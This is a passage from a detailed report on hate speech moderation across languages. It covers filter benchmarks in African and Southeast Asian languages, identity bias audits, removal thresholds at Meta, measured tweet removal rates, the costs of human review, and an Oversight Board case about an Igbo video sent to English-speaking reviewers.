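The fine-tuned model averaged 78 across all three categories, against about 71 for GPT-4o. But in Yoruba it could hardly recognise hate. Its overall Yoruba score in the same run was still 59 because it did well on abusive and neutral tweets, so anyone who looked only at the overall score would have missed the failure.

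The number of training examples does not fully explain the differences, since Yoruba and Zulu both had fewer than 200 hateful tweets. One possible reason for the gap between them is that nearly all the Zulu hate attacked ethnicity, perhaps through a few recognisable words, while the Yoruba hate was spread over ethnicity, politics, religion and other targets.

All these scores come from tweets the team selected because they were likely to contain hate, and filters do much worse on a representative day of posts. Muhammad and colleagues say nobody should use models built on their data to remove posts automatically.

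### Is the shortage of data political?

Shahid and colleagues argue that the term "data scarcity" is misleading because it makes the result of decisions sound like a natural condition. In their account, colonial governments and churches suppressed languages such as Quechua, which left little digital text. Companies now hold most of the posts that speakers write, deny researchers access to them, and invest little in markets that bring in little revenue. A former Meta employee said that the safety team put the United States first because most revenue came from Western markets. When the Quechua linguist's group approached Google about building a collection, the company proposed that they work as volunteers. Access to computing power follows the same pattern, since Swahili engineers could not buy suitable chips in Kenya or Tanzania and relied on contacts in the US.

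The interviews can't show how much each of these causes contributes. Academics who want data have an interest in blaming the companies that withhold it, and the companies cite privacy, which is a real concern with people's posts. Still, *AfriHate* gives the argument about investment some strong support. Five native speakers labelled the roughly 21,000 tweets in its Swahili collection, some of which came from older datasets, and this was enough for one of the best results in the table. A company of Meta's size could pay for that in any language with a few million speakers. If it hasn't, that is probably not because the data is impossible to get.

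The same results weaken the technical half of the argument, which is that more data would not help much while models are designed around English. Swahili and Zulu both build long words from many parts, yet AfroXLMR-76L does well in both without a grammar-based word splitter. Better splitting may well matter for Quechua, which has far less text to learn from, but larger languages seem to need labelled posts more urgently.

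Shahid and colleagues recommend legal access to platform data for researchers, paid work for local labellers, and published precision and recall for each language. Data access would help Tamil or Swahili more than Chakma, because a small community may not have enough public posts to collect and would then need to write examples itself.

### When naming a group changes the score

Even with plentiful data, a filter can learn to treat the name of a group as evidence of hate. If most posts in its training data that mention Muslims are attacks on them, the filter will give "My neighbours are Muslim" a higher hate score than "My neighbours are Christian". Researchers call this identity bias and test for it by changing only the name of the group and comparing the scores.

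An early Bengali test of this kind examined sentiment tools, which rate text from negative to positive. Moderation systems sometimes draw on these tools, though they aren't hate speech filters. In *The "Colonial Impulse" of Natural Language Processing*, Das, Guha and colleagues (2024) audited 13 tools they had found in public code libraries in November 2022. They ran pairs of sentences that differed only in gender (about 25,000 pairs), religion (Hindu or Muslim, about 12,000) or nationality (Bangladeshi or Indian, about 14,000). They also tested indirect signs of identity, such as names or the choice between "jol" and "pani", two Bengali words for water.

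Nine of the 13 tools treated women and men differently, five biased in one direction and four in the other. Nine were also biased towards one of the religions, again split five to four. On nationality, ten were biased in one direction, two in the other, and one showed no bias. The tools often rated a sentence more negatively when it named a nationality than when the wording implied it.

Choosing a different tool could therefore reverse which group was treated worse. Das and colleagues found no conclusive link between the tools' biases and their developers' gender, religion or nationality, though the developers of only seven tools had disclosed these details. With so many sentence pairs, even a small bias is statistically detectable, so the number of biased tools doesn't show how much harm they would do. Most of these tools were small hobby or research projects, and better Bengali models have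 appeared since.

Commercial services had similar trouble in English, where they should be at their best. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent more than five million queries to five moderation services between March and August 2024. Websites pay for most of these services, send them comments and get back a score for each. The audit used four collections of English text, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless items. The table shows the error rates on two of them, one with mostly open abuse and one with mostly implied hate:

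| Service | Open abuse: harmless flagged | Open abuse: hate missed | Implied hate: harmless flagged | Implied hate: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 13% | 25% |
| Google | 58% | 2% | 50% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 28% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17% | 26% | 9% | 53% |
| Perspective | 3% | 21% | 22% | 55% |

Every service missed implied hate more often than explicit hate. On both collections, Google's missed the least hate but flagged at least half of the harmless items. On a third collection, it flagged 385 of 400 sentences about Jewish people, only 200 of which were hateful.

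Hartmann and colleagues isolated the effect of group names by swapping terms for marginalised groups with terms for dominant ones in about 35,000 sentence pairs. "Gay" had one of the largest effects, raising scores by 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. A harmless post that would otherwise score 0.50 would reach 0.74, enough to send it to a reviewer under the example thresholds used earlier. Terms for women and Black people had small effects, and terms for Latino people often lowered the score slightly.

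The training data probably explains this. In one of the four collections, 85% of the sentences containing a neutral term for a marginalised group were labelled as hate. A model trained on such data can classify most of these sentences correctly by flagging any that name the group. Words such as "lucky" and "health" lowered the hate score, so a politely worded attack could pass the filter.

The audit covered eight groups, including Muslims, women and disabled people, but no castes or Indigenous peoples of the Global South. The name "Chakma" is probably too rare in English training data for a filter to have learned a strong association between it and abuse. A filter trained on Bengali text collected by searching for ethnic abuse could easily learn one, and would then flag Chakma users for naming their own group.

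### Testing with matched sentences

An ordinary test set tells engineers how often a filter is wrong but not what confuses it. Functional tests use short sentences written to check one ability at a time. For the slur in the example, they might include:

- "You people are all [slur]s." (an attack, which the filter should flag)
- "He called me a [slur] and everyone laughed." (its target quoting it, which the filter should leave alone)
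- "No Chakma is a [slur]." (a negation, also to be left alone)

A filter that reacts only to the slur will flag all three. It might still score well on an ordinary test set, because most posts that contain the slur are attacks.

Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues (2026), in *SEAHateCheck*, built such tests for Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, adapting an English suite called HateCheck. Language models drafted translations of 655 sentence templates, and native speakers corrected them. Local experts chose the groups to insert, with national laws as a guide. Three native speakers per language then checked a sample of about 16,400 sentences, and the team kept the roughly 13,600 on which all three agreed and raised no objection. They also ran an earlier suite that includes Tamil. The table gives F1 scores for six of the twelve models they tested, before any fine-tuning:

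| Model | Indonesian | Vietnamese | Thai | Tagalog | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 89 | 88 | 80 | 83 | 86 |
| Gemini (Google) | 85 | 80 | 76 | 79 | 81 |
| Gemma (Google, open) | 80 | 83 | 77 | 77 | 78 |
| DeepSeek | 74 | 77 | 67 | 66 | 68 |
| Llama 8B (Meta, open) | 65 | 72 | 69 | 59 | 59 |
| Pangea (open) | 68 | 74 | 57 | 54 | 57 |

The choice of model affected scores more than the language did. o3 scored higher in its worst language than Pangea did in its best. The stronger models also scored more evenly across languages, with a gap of nine points between o3's best and worst languages and twenty between Pangea's. Pangea's original training left out Tagalog, which probably explains its score of 54 in that language.

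The results for each ability are less encouraging. Before fine-tuning, the models handled threats, slurs and hateful swearing well. They did worst on sentences that quote or mention hate in order to condemn it, and negation also caused many errors. Fine-tuning on local posts raised the scores for condemnation, but several models still misclassified most of these sentences, so a filter like this would delete the Chakma woman's reply to her attacker. The posts used for fine-tuning contained plenty of open hate but few replies to it, so the models learned little about the difference between hate and condemnation of it.

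Fine-tuning had mixed effects. It raised the score of one regional model, SEA-LION, from 58 to 74 in Tagalog but lowered another's, Ministral, from 67 to 56 in Indonesian. Ng and colleagues suspect the drop came from the Indonesian training data, in which harmless posts far outnumbered hateful ones. The models recognised attacks on religion and ethnicity more reliably than attacks involving gender, sexuality or disability.

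The suite's sentences are cleaner than real posts. It has no separate tests for sentences that mix languages, such as Tagalog and English, although Ng and colleagues describe this as a frequent way to evade filters in the region. About two thirds of the sentences are hateful, compared with well under 1% of real tweets, so the scores can't show how many harmless posts a platform would delete.

### Language models as moderators

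A large language model can classify posts in a language that has no labelled collection if a company gives it a written policy and a few examples. GPT-4o's average score in the 15 African languages was about 62 with no examples and 71 with 20. In Yoruba and Somali, where hateful training posts were scarce, it detected hate better than the fine-tuned model did. When a platform changes its rules, it can also rewrite the instructions instead of collecting and labelling thousands of posts again.

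It is less clear whether these models can recognize a post's purpose. In their October 2026 test of five open systems, Sabadin and colleagues included three language models built to screen for unsafe text: a small and a larger version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, and a research model called PolyGuard. Using hateful sentences without slurs or swearing and harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as replies condemning it, they measured how often a system scored a random hateful sentence higher than a random harmless one. Random guessing would get this right 50% of the time.

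In nine of the eleven languages, including English, Spanish and Mandarin, the small Qwen3Guard averaged 65% and the two larger models 81%. In Arabic, the small model scored 55% and both larger ones 59%. In Hindi written in Latin letters, all three scored 54%, barely better than chance. Native speakers averaged 86% in Arabic and 92% in Hindi on the same sentences, using a comparable measure. PolyGuard's developers had trained it on both languages, so a lack of training data in those languages doesn't fully explain the problem.

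This seems to contradict the Southeast Asian results, in which the better models were also more even, but the tests differ in several ways. Sabadin and colleagues left out the slurs and open threats that models detect easily, while the scores in *SEAHateCheck* include them. Romanised Hindi also adds a script problem that Indonesian, Tagalog and Vietnamese do not have, because people normally write all three in Latin letters. A Bengali slur in Latin letters is more like the Hindi case, so a model's good score in Vietnamese is weak evidence that it would help the woman in the example.

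Measuring only false alarms or only missed hate would hide some of a filter's failures. The larger Qwen3Guard flagged 20% of the harmless Hindi sentences, a lower share than in any other language, but missed 77% of the implied hate in Hindi, compared with 9% in English. PolyGuard missed less but flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in every language, including 69% in Arabic.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to these models, because their makers designed them to screen requests to chatbots, not social media posts. All three authors also work for or advise Tuteliq, a company that sells an alternative to word-based filtering. Neither they nor Ng and colleagues tested the strongest models available in late 2026, which may well do better in Arabic and romanised Hindi. But such models could be too expensive to run on most posts. A platform that checks billions of comments a day has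 a reason to use the smallest model that does well enough on average, and small models had the most trouble with Tagalog and Tamil.

Relying on language models also gives a few companies more influence over moderation everywhere. Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025) summarises a June 2025 panel with speakers from digital rights groups and an industry body, which discussed how a handful of firms build the models that others deploy. A platform in Dhaka or Nairobi that couldn't afford to build its own filter can now rent a fairly good one, but it also inherits that model's errors. If the model fails to detect the anti-Chakma slur, the woman may face the same failure on every platform that uses it.

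## Setting the removal threshold and the amount of human review

A platform with a filter has to choose the score at which software removes a post and how many of the remaining posts human reviewers will read. Both choices are difficult mainly because hate speech is rare.

Suppose a platform screens 1,000,000 posts and 0.29% of them are hateful, the average share that Tonneau and colleagues estimated for Twitter. That makes 2,900 hateful posts and 997,100 harmless ones. The table compares two filters with invented error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless posts that a filter flags.

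| | Well-served language | Poorly served language |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 80% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 1% | 2% |
| Hateful posts caught | 2,320 | 1,450 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 9,971 | 19,942 |
| Precision | 19% | 7% |

There are 344 harmless posts for every hateful one, so a filter with a 1% false alarm rate would wrongly flag more than three times as many posts as there are hateful posts on the platform. If p is the share of posts that are hateful, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then precision is rp / (rp + f(1 − p)). When p is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator unless f is also very small. To reach 90% precision at 80% recall, the first filter could flag only about one harmless post in 3,900.

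The same filter is also less precise in a language with less hate. With the error rates in the first column, its precision would be 33% in French, where Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.60% of tweets were hateful, and 8% in Portuguese, where 0.11% were. Low precision in one language therefore doesn't by itself show that the filter is bad at recognizing hate in that language.

Rarity also helps explain why filters do much worse in use than in tests. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared filters by average precision, which summarises precision across all thresholds. The filters averaged 87 out of 100 on short functional tests, 40 on academic collections of posts and 9 on random tweets.

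To get equal precision in both of the languages in the illustration, a platform has to set a higher removal threshold in the poorly served one, which leaves more hate speech up in that language. If it accepts lower precision there, it removes more lawful posts. The platform can avoid this choice only with a better filter or more human review.

### How Meta has moved its thresholds

After the Hamas attack on Israel on October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the scores at which its filters removed content. According to the Oversight Board, the change covered hate speech and three other policies, and applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages. The Middle East Institute reports that Meta normally required 80% certainty before removing an inflammatory Instagram comment, but cut this to 40% in Israel, Lebanon, Syria, Egypt and the occupied Palestinian territory, and then to 25% in the Palestinian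 territory alone. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What’s Fair in Suppressing Comments in the Palestinian Territories* (2023), a Wall Street Journal story, reported that a Meta manager said hateful comments had kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territory. Many objections then appeared on an internal forum for Muslim employees.

There is a case for lowering a threshold in a crisis, because a surge in hateful comments raises p and so makes a filter more precise at any given threshold. But 25% is very low. If the scores were accurate, about three in four comments scoring just above it were harmless, and the scores may well have been less accurate in Palestinian Arabic than in English. The filter could also remove a Palestinian user's comment when it would have left up a comment with the same score in Israel.

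In 2025 Meta moved the other way. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two in ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and said the company had since halved its mistakes in the United States. One main reason was that Meta required "more confidence that content violates our policies before we remove it", according to a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*. Facebook took action on 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, its lowest figure since 2018, according to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*. Meta had also narrowed its rules and stopped searching for most hate by then, so the drop doesn't show how much hate the higher thresholds left up.

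Meta now publishes its worldwide precision, which its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. These figures are compatible with the 19% in the illustration, because a company can reach high precision by removing only the posts it is surest about. A filter that removed 100 of the million posts, 91 of them correctly, would have a precision of 91% and a recall of 3%. Meta's figures also combine all its policies, from hate to nudity and drug sales, and come without a recall figure or a breakdown by language. If 1% of removals were in a language where half of them were wrong, improving that language's precision to 91% would raise the worldwide figure by less than half a percentage point.

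Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the company's wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, a more flattering figure. People posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so this ceiling would still allow hundreds of millions of mistakes.

Meta measures precision by having people relabel a sample of its decisions, with a third person settling disagreements in some cases (Meta, *Precision metric*). In *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), who work at Meta, write that automated systems now decide essentially every eligible post unless the law requires a person, and that people's work has shifted to measuring the results. They warn that these reviewers use the same rulebook and tools as the system they check, so they can't see an error in the rulebook. For instance, when Meta deleted the Kenyan comment containing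 "tugeges", a reviewer following the outdated slur list would have counted the deletion as correct.

### What happened to hateful tweets

Tonneau and colleagues could measure what Meta's reports leave out because they started from a representative sample of posts, including those that nobody had flagged. They drew their samples from all 375 million tweets posted on September 21, 2022, about a month before Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X). Another group had collected the tweets about ten minutes after each was posted.

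The researchers sampled 45,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish) and 45,000 from each of four countries where Twitter users mainly write in English (India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States), 540,000 in total. Two thirds of each sample was random, and the rest favoured tweets with more likes, replies and shares. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral under Twitter's policy at the time. "Offensive" meant insults and swearing that did not attack a protected group, which the policy allowed. In February 2023, five months after the tweets were posted, the researchers checked which were still online.

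The table covers the random samples in the eight languages. The last column shows how much more likely each type of tweet was to disappear than a neutral tweet, after adjusting for language and for features of the tweet and its author.

| Type of tweet | Number found | Gone after five months | Extra chance of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 706 | 20% | about 0 points |
| Adult content | 1,269 | 50% | 17 points |
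| Scam | 147 | 56% | 29 points |

Other versions of the analysis put the extra chance of removal for hateful tweets at up to 2.8 points, still far below the other two. Even the 20% overstates how much Twitter removed, because it includes tweets that users deleted themselves. The only removals that were certainly Twitter's came from account suspensions, which took down 8.6% of the hateful tweets.

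Of 60 tweets that called for or threatened violence against a group, 12 (20%) were gone, the same share as for other hateful tweets. One that stayed up read, in the team's reworded translation, "Let's eradicate the indigenous people, starting with you". With so few violent tweets, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more, so Twitter may still have given them slightly higher priority. Ambiguity doesn't seem to explain the low rate, because tweets that all three labellers had called hateful were no more likely to disappear than tweets that only one had.

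Twitter also did not concentrate on the hate that most people saw. In the samples that favoured popular tweets, hateful tweets with more early engagement were, if anything, slightly less likely to disappear. Twitter could have reduced a tweet's visibility instead of deleting it, which the team could not observe directly. But if Twitter had consistently hidden violent hate within minutes, those tweets should have received less early engagement than similar tweets, and they did not.

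All the tweets were posted before the change of owner, but the five months before the second check continued past it. Tonneau and colleagues attribute the low removal rate mostly to the old management, whose moderation team stayed for about a month. Excluding accounts that the new owner had reinstated changed none of their results. Their figures are consistent with the few earlier estimates they cite. A 2020 study of English tweets found that 3.6% of hateful tweets were gone after a month, and leaked documents suggest that Facebook removed about 5% of hate speech in 2021.

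None of this describes X today. For the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *X Content Moderation Failure*, researchers reported 300 hateful posts to X in August 2023, and 259 of them (86%) were still up a week later. The researchers picked the posts by hand, three from each of 100 accounts, so this figure is not comparable with the 80% that stayed up in the representative sample.

### Ranking posts for reviewers

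Filters that are too inaccurate for choosing which posts to delete can still be good for choosing which posts people should read first. When Tonneau and colleagues sorted the tweets by score, about half of the hateful ones were in the top 3.2%.

In the illustration with a million posts, the top 3.2% would be 32,000 posts, 1,450 of them hateful. Deleting them all would be a mistake, because more than 95% are harmless. Triage would instead use the filter to select these posts and have a person decide which to remove. One in 22 of the posts reviewed would be hateful, rather than one in 345. Reviewers can also recognise many of the false alarms near the top. In the top 0.5%, 38% of the tweets were merely offensive, and others quoted hate without endorsing it.

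Reviewers have to read further down the list in some languages than in others. *HateDay* covered the same day but used a broader definition of hate, which included attacks on political groups. Reading the top 1% of tweets would catch 20–40% of the hate in most languages and countries. Reading the top 10% would catch 70–90% in most of them, but only 40% in Turkish. In English, the top 10% was 5.1 million tweets a day.

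The order of the list also affects which groups moderation protects. *HateDay* examined the hateful tweets ranked below the top 1%, which a platform with few reviewers would never reach. Gender-based attacks were overrepresented among these tweets in 7 of the 12 samples, while religion-based attacks were underrepresented in 10. A platform that reviews only the top of the list would therefore often miss a larger share of hate against women than of hate against religious groups.

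### How much protection reviewers could give

Tonneau and colleagues simulated triage to estimate what it could achieve. The filter scores every tweet, reviewers read the highest-scoring tweets first, and every hateful tweet they read is removed before more people see it. Each reviewer reads 100 tweets an hour for eight hours, and three reviewers read each tweet, so the team clears about 267 tweets a day per reviewer. The researchers used X's reported moderator numbers for each language from late 2023 and assumed that 31% of the moderators' work concerned hate. They measured exposure by the likes, replies and shares that hateful tweets received in their first ten minutes.

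With that staffing, reviewers would have prevented 24.5% of exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages for which X reported numbers. The reduction would have been substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

About 1,000 moderators would be enough to prevent most exposure to hate speech in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many for a similar result. This is mainly because people posted roughly nine times as many tweets in Arabic. Hate speech was about equally common in the two languages, so Arabic would need about nine times the staff even if its filter were as good. The Arabic filter was also somewhat worse, with an average precision of 8 out of 100, compared with 12 for German.

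Spanish speakers would have got almost no protection, even though the best filter for Spanish scored 28, more than twice as high as the best one for German. Spanish had about as many tweets as Arabic, but X had not staffed Spanish moderation in proportion to that volume.

The simulation multiplies each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement. This moves widely seen hate up the list, which is efficient because 11% of hateful tweets received 80% of the engagement. But the logarithm of one is zero, so a tweet with no likes, shares or replies gets a priority of zero, however hateful it is. Two thirds of the hateful tweets had no engagement in their first ten minutes. Some probably reached nobody, but others may have been replies to the person they attacked. The slur under the Chakma woman's photo would go to the bottom of the list if nobody had reacted to it, and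 the simulation would count leaving it up as no exposure. A platform could avoid this by ranking comments aimed at a particular person separately.

### What it would cost

Tonneau and colleagues then calculated the cost of preventing 80% of exposure to hate. They assumed that English moderators earn $20 an hour and adjusted this wage to local prices for other languages, which gave $4.53 for Arabic (based on prices in Egypt) and $10.94 for Spanish (based on Mexico). Moderating all eight languages would require about 21,700 positions and cost about $400 million a year, or 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion. English alone would cost 1.3% of revenue, and German about $21 million.

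Some of these assumptions make the estimate too high. With one reviewer per tweet instead of three, the total falls to 2.6% of revenue, though the simulation does not account for one person making more mistakes than a panel. Platforms also have private filters and user reports to help find hate. Other assumptions make the estimate too low, since it covers reviewers' wages but not managers, training, offices or software. Reading 80% of all hateful tweets, including those with no engagement, would cost twice the original estimate, or 16.6% of revenue.

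The team calls moderation on this scale financially feasible because it would cost less than the largest fines for neglecting it. Britain's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide revenue, and Germany's law at the time allowed up to €50 million. The comparison is convincing for English and German. Given the margin of error, the total cost for all eight languages is less clearly below the British maximum, and it exceeds the 6% maximum under the EU's Digital Services Act.

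The comparison with fines is much weaker for users in the Global South. The team's figures imply that human review would cost about 2.1% of revenue for English, French and German combined, and about 5.8% for the other five languages, despite lower wages. Most speakers of those five languages live outside the EU and the UK, so the regulators who could impose these fines have no mandate to protect them. A company that hired reviewers only to avoid European penalties would have little reason to hire them for Egypt or Indonesia.

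### Was enforcement biased by language?

The simulation suggests unequal protection, but the removals that Tonneau and colleagues measured do not show it:

| Language | Hateful tweets in random sample | Gone after five months | Simulated protection with reported staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 58 | 26% | substantial |
| Indonesian | 37 | 24% | no staffing figure |
| Turkish | 151 | 23% | no staffing figure |
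| Arabic | 76 | 22% | close to zero |
| French | 181 | 20% | substantial |
| Spanish | 97 | 18% | close to zero |
| German | 74 | 16% | substantial |
| Portuguese | 32 | 9% | close to zero |

Hate speech in Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish disappeared more often than hate speech in German, even though Germany was the only country in the study with a law requiring its removal. However, the differences between languages could be due to chance (p = 0.15 in the main statistical test).

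That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the samples were small. The test could reliably detect only gaps of at least 18 to 26 percentage points between a language and English, about as large as the average removal rate. Two other versions of the test found differences, one after adjusting for scams and adult content in a third of the data (p = 0.03) and the other using account suspensions (p < 0.001). But no single language differed significantly once the team corrected for the number of comparisons, so neither version shows that Twitter favoured a particular language. The country samples were just as inconclusive, with 19% of hateful tweets gone in India, 15% in the United States, 10% in Kenya and 8% in Nigeria.

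Similar removal rates can also have different causes. Twitter suspended 27% of all Arabic-language accounts in the sample, but only 12% of those that had posted hate. The English figures were 11% and 12%. Some of the hateful Arabic tweets probably disappeared in a purge of spam and pornography accounts, which would have done little to deter people from posting hate.

The simulated and measured results are compatible because the simulation shows only what reviewers could have achieved with systematic triage. If Twitter had used its English-speaking reviewers that way, hateful English tweets should have disappeared far more often than neutral ones, but they did not. Enforcement seems to have been weak in every language, which left little room for differences between them. The study therefore neither supports nor rules out the claim that Twitter removed less hate in Arabic or Turkish than in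 English. It supports the narrower claim that X later gave Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese too few reviewers for the amount people post in them. That inequality would matter more if the company started enforcing its rules seriously.

The study also can't answer the question for smaller languages. The team chose widely used languages that already had at least one hate speech dataset, and did not test Bengali or Amharic. It also relied on Twitter's language labels, so a code-mixed post could end up in the wrong sample.

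There is better evidence of language bias at Meta, where it took the form of excessive removal. *Meta struggles with moderation in Hebrew, according to ex-employee and internal documents*, a news article archived by News Sniffer, describes an independent analysis commissioned by Meta and published in 2022. During the 2021 Israeli-Palestinian conflict, Meta's systems flagged Arabic content at a "significantly higher" rate than Hebrew, even after adjusting for the number of speakers, and Arabic speakers lost more posts. The flagging rates differed partly because Meta had a filter for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew.

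### Money or technology?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate reflects "resource allocation, not technical limits". The Spanish result is good evidence for this, since a fairly good filter was available but reviewers were not. The difference between hate and scams also supports this conclusion, although scams may simply be easier to detect. The team checked whether Twitter was just targeting accounts that looked automated, but this explained only about a quarter of the difference.

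An earlier experiment suggests that some hateful tweets stayed up because nobody at Twitter had looked at them. In *The Economics of Content Moderation*, Jiménez-Durán (2021) reported randomly chosen hateful tweets to Twitter and found that this made Twitter more likely to remove them.

However, the conclusion depends on reviewers recognising hate correctly and acting within minutes. The team's trained labellers agreed with each other only moderately (0.50 after correcting for chance), and the lead researcher rechecked every tweet that any of them had labelled hateful. Commercial reviewers working at 100 tweets an hour would probably do worse. The simulation also covers only text, but much hate appears in images and video.

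In some languages, it is hard to tell whether money or technology limits moderation. The best available filter for Turkish was Perspective, which did not officially support Turkish and had an average precision of 2 out of 100. Such a poor filter makes review expensive because people have to read far more tweets to find the same amount of hate. But the filter may be poor because nobody paid for a better one. Judging by the Swahili collection in *AfriHate*, labelling enough tweets to build a better filter would cost a large platform very little compared with employing thousands of reviewers.

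Tonneau and colleagues are probably right that money is the main limit on moderating hate that spreads widely in a major language. Their argument is weaker for abuse that few people see and for languages where filters barely work.

Meta, however, is replacing human reviewers with AI. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, say the change could have large benefits, including fewer wrongful removals, if it meets its goals.

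Tonneau and colleagues tested one large language model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, with a short definition of hate and no examples. It caught much of the hate but also flagged a very large number of harmless tweets. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and a platform could give them its full policy and more context. It could also use a model to classify only the few percent of posts that a cheaper filter ranks highest. About one in 20 of those posts is hateful, so false alarms would lower precision less. This might replace some of the 21,700 reviewers in the simulation, but a platform would first need to test it on representative posts in each language.

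## Sending each post to a reviewer who can understand it

Each post has to reach a reviewer who can read it, however many reviewers the platform employs. In a process engineers call routing, software first predicts the post's language, and the platform then places the post in a particular team's queue.

Meta normally sends a post in a supported language to a team that reads that language. It sends a post in an unsupported language to what it calls language-agnostic reviewers, who cover many languages and work from machine translations. A few cases also reach specialists, for instance after the Oversight Board raises them with Meta.

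If the software labels the comment under the Chakma woman's photo as English, it goes to a reviewer who can't read it. If it goes to a language-agnostic reviewer, the translation may turn the slur into a harmless word. Better language detection would stop the comment from going to English-speaking reviewers, but it wouldn't improve the translation or help a Bengali team recognize the slur.

### A Nigerian video with an English caption

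The Oversight Board's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa*, a decision from October 2024, describes a routing failure in unusual detail. In December 2023, a Facebook user in Nigeria posted a video of two bleeding, frightened men on the ground near a pole and a rope. People around them ask questions in Igbo, which has tens of millions of speakers. One man gives his name and says he was beaten for having sex with another man, and a bystander kicks one of the two. The user's English caption called it "funny" that both men were married. Nigeria criminalises same-sex relationships, so the video exposed the men to prosecution as well as more violence.

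Between December and February, 92 users filed 112 reports against the video, mostly for hate speech or for violence and incitement. Two reviewers decided it broke no rule. One of the users appealed, and another reviewer upheld the decision. Meta removed the video only in May 2024, after the Board raised the case. By then it had been on Facebook for about five months and had more than 3.6 million views and about 5,000 shares.

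Meta told the Board that its software had labelled the post as English because of the caption and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. If the software had detected the Igbo speech, the post should have gone to language-agnostic reviewers, because Meta does not support Igbo for routine review.

But language explains only part of the failure. The Board found that the post broke four rules by revealing the identity of men alleged to be gay, mocking the victims of a hate crime, making fun of their injuries, and adding sadistic remarks to a scene of brutality. A reviewer could have recognised most of this from the pictures and the English caption without knowing Igbo.

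According to Meta, the reviewers seem to have considered only a rule against bullying that covers claims about a private person's sexual orientation. Under that rule, Meta removes a post only if the person who reports it is the person shown, with a matching name and face. None of the 92 users who reported the video was one of the two men, so the reviewers left it up. The condition makes some sense for teasing among friends, where an outsider can't tell whether the target minds, but not for two men whom a crowd has just beaten. Meta's separate rule against "outing", or exposing someone as a member of a group at risk, has no such condition, but the reviewers did not apply it.

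All three reviewers made the same mistake, which suggests a shared cause, such as their training or instructions. If each reviewer independently had a 20% chance of error, all three would be wrong less than 1% of the time. Repeated review protects users much less when every reviewer has learned the same wrong procedure.

Meta later told the Board that the men were speaking Swahili, an East African language, then corrected this to Igbo. The mistake played no part in the original reviews, but it is striking because Meta was by then examining a single video and employed a few Igbo speakers it could have asked.

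The delay had further effects. The Board found other copies of the video still on Facebook after Meta had removed the original. Meta then deleted them and added the video to a bank that automatically detects new uploads. The user who posted the original received no penalty, because Meta does not issue standard strikes for posts more than 90 days old.

Meta said it did not support Igbo because demand for moderation in the language was low. If the company measures demand by the number of posts its software labels as Igbo, this reasoning is partly circular, because the software counts every Igbo video with an English caption as English. A lack of technology is also a weak excuse for not moderating written Igbo, since the fine-tuned *AfriHate* model scored higher in Igbo than in any other language in the comparison above. But that model could not have processed speech in a video.

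### What the Board recommended

The Board made four recommendations. Meta's *Homophobic Violence in West Africa* (2024) gives the company's answers as of December 2024:

| Recommendation | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| Name LGBTQ+ people in countries such as Nigeria as an example in the public rule against outing | Accepted in full |
| Measure how accurately Meta enforces that rule and publish the results | Accepted in part. Meta will measure a broader category and study whether it can measure outing separately |
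| Detect unsupported languages precisely and give language-agnostic reviewers accurate translations | Accepted in part. Meta will keep improving detection, translation and staffing |
| Send any post containing an unsupported language to language-agnostic reviewers, and let reviewers re-route such posts | Accepted in part. Reviewers can already re-route posts, but Meta often prefers a regional team |

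When Meta's reviewers remove a post for outing, they label it only as "harm against people", a category that also covers several other violations. Meta therefore had no ready way to tell how often its reviewers made mistakes about outing, in Igbo or any other language. Meta could find routing errors by asking native speakers to identify the language of a random sample of posts from each country, including any speech in videos, and then checking which queue each post had gone to.

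Meta and the Board also disagreed about who should handle a language that no reviewer speaks. Meta argued that people who know the region often judge such posts better than people relying on a translation. When a post mixes languages, reviewers assess the part they understand and pass the rest on with a note. Meta's argument is plausible for the Nigerian video, since a Yoruba speaker in Lagos would probably understand the danger to the two men. It is less convincing for the Chakma woman, because a regional team in Bangladesh would probably be Bengali.

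Meta was also adding AI-written notes that explain slurs and local events to reviewers, and working on software that suggests which rule a post may break. If the software suggested the right rule, it would address the mistake in the Nigerian case more directly than better translation would.

### Three ways of organising review

Platforms differ in how much they adapt their rules and teams to each country. Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) compared these approaches in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit. They studied Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua, the same languages as in the interviews with filter builders. Over 18 months they interviewed 69 people, including moderators and company staff, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users in ten countries. They also held focus groups with 25 users and creators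 in North Africa and roundtables with 39 language technology experts.

| Approach | Examples | Rules | Reviewers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
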